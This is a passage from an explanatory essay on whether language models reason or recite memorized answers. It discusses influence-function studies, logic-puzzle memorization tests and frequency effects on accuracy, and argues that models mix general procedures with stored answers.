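
A model can also calculate correctly and still give a wrong answer. For months questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the transplant revealed the right sum (here, 30) in 63% of attempts. The model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month. Feucht and colleagues did not test other number bases, and they warn that other models may work differently. But if a model used this kind of adder in base 9, we would expect it to fail similarly, by finding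 the correct base-10 sum and not converting it.

### Which documents an answer depends on

If models recite solutions to mathematics problems, their answers should depend on documents that contain those solutions. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) with influence functions, the method Grosse and others had used to study the order of facts. They ranked 5 million training documents by their estimated effect on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions.

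For the factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they almost never contained it, even when the answer appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The influential documents often showed how to solve that type of problem, for example with a formula or code for the slope of a line. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that used different numbers, whereas the influential documents were mostly different for each factual question. Individual documents also had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones.

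Ruis and colleagues describe this as a generalizable strategy that is unlike retrieval. Their results are strong evidence against verbatim recall and a stored table. They are weaker evidence against narrow procedures, because a model that has learned only a recipe for slopes would also depend on documents that teach the recipe. The study used easy mathematical problems, which the models could solve at least 80% of the time, and looked for shared influence only within one type of problem.

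If models learn procedures from examples, developers could teach procedures directly. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tried this by training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, and reports that they then learned language, code and mathematics better. This suggests that some of what a model learns about handling information can be learned separately from knowledge of particular subjects.

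### Measuring memorization on logic puzzles

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that he and Ann are both knights. If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, but then her statement would be false. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. If Bob instead says that exactly one of them is a knight, then he is a knight and Ann is a knave.

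*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) uses such changes to measure the degree of memorization. It compares changes to a puzzle's wording, such as new names, with changes to its logic, such as a new statement for Bob. Models showed more memorization when the logic changed. A model that had stored only the exact text should have had trouble with both kinds of change, so these models had learned something at least partly independent of the wording. But what they learned was more tied to particular puzzles than a general method would be.

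The puzzles were also hard for models without special training. Apart from o1, none of the 17 models tested solved more than 70% of two-person puzzles or 11% of eight-person puzzles. Memorization that helps with familiar puzzles can thus exist alongside a limited ability to solve new ones. The small network that Wang, Yue and colleagues trained on invented facts showed a similar overlap, since it first stored combined facts and later learned to combine facts itself.

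### Whether a mixture predicts anything

Given these findings, it makes more sense to ask which parts of a particular answer depend on familiar material, and how far the rest would carry over to a new case, than to ask whether a whole model is reasoning or reciting. Claude 3.5 Haiku recites 6 + 9 while calculating 36 + 59, and o1 handles one kind of acronym easily but needs more steps for another.

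A critic could object that the mixture view explains every result equally well, because we can attribute success on an unfamiliar task to the general part and failure to the memorized part. The critic is right that the view predicts nothing when it is used this way.

The idea that models mix general rules with stored answers makes predictions if researchers estimate how common a task is before they test models on it. Among equally hard versions of a task, accuracy should rise with frequency, and equally common versions should get similar scores. Accuracy would not rise with frequency if a model used one general rule, and a model with only stored answers would fail on rare versions altogether. McCoy and colleagues made the first prediction before testing, and their results for sorting words and numbers agree with it. GPT-4's scores on rare shifts are so close to zero that they look like pure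 recall, while o1's are a better example of a mixture.

The view also predicts that as a model improves, its scores on common and rare versions will both approach 100%, hiding the effect of frequency. The rare versions should still take more work, and the gap in accuracy should return on harder examples. Both happened with o1, but only on some tasks. For three of the five pairs of tasks, it used about the same number of tokens on both versions.

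Studying the network itself lets researchers make more specific predictions. Damage to a shared component should impair every task that uses it, including tasks that look unrelated, while damage to a heuristic should mainly impair the problems it applies to. The experiments on Llama found both effects. Once researchers know what a component does, they can also predict which changes to a task will leave it working. For example, a component that adds in base 10 should work more easily with new units than with a new base.

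The mixture view can't predict a new commercial model's score on a new task from general principles. That would require knowing how often similar tasks occurred in the model's training, which developers rarely disclose, and how much of its method is shared between tasks, which researchers have worked out only for simple operations in a few models. The view would be hard to defend if a model made many mistakes on shift ciphers but made them equally often for every shift and for likely and unlikely sentences, and reasoned for the same length of time in each case. Its errors would then look like slips in applying a single rule.
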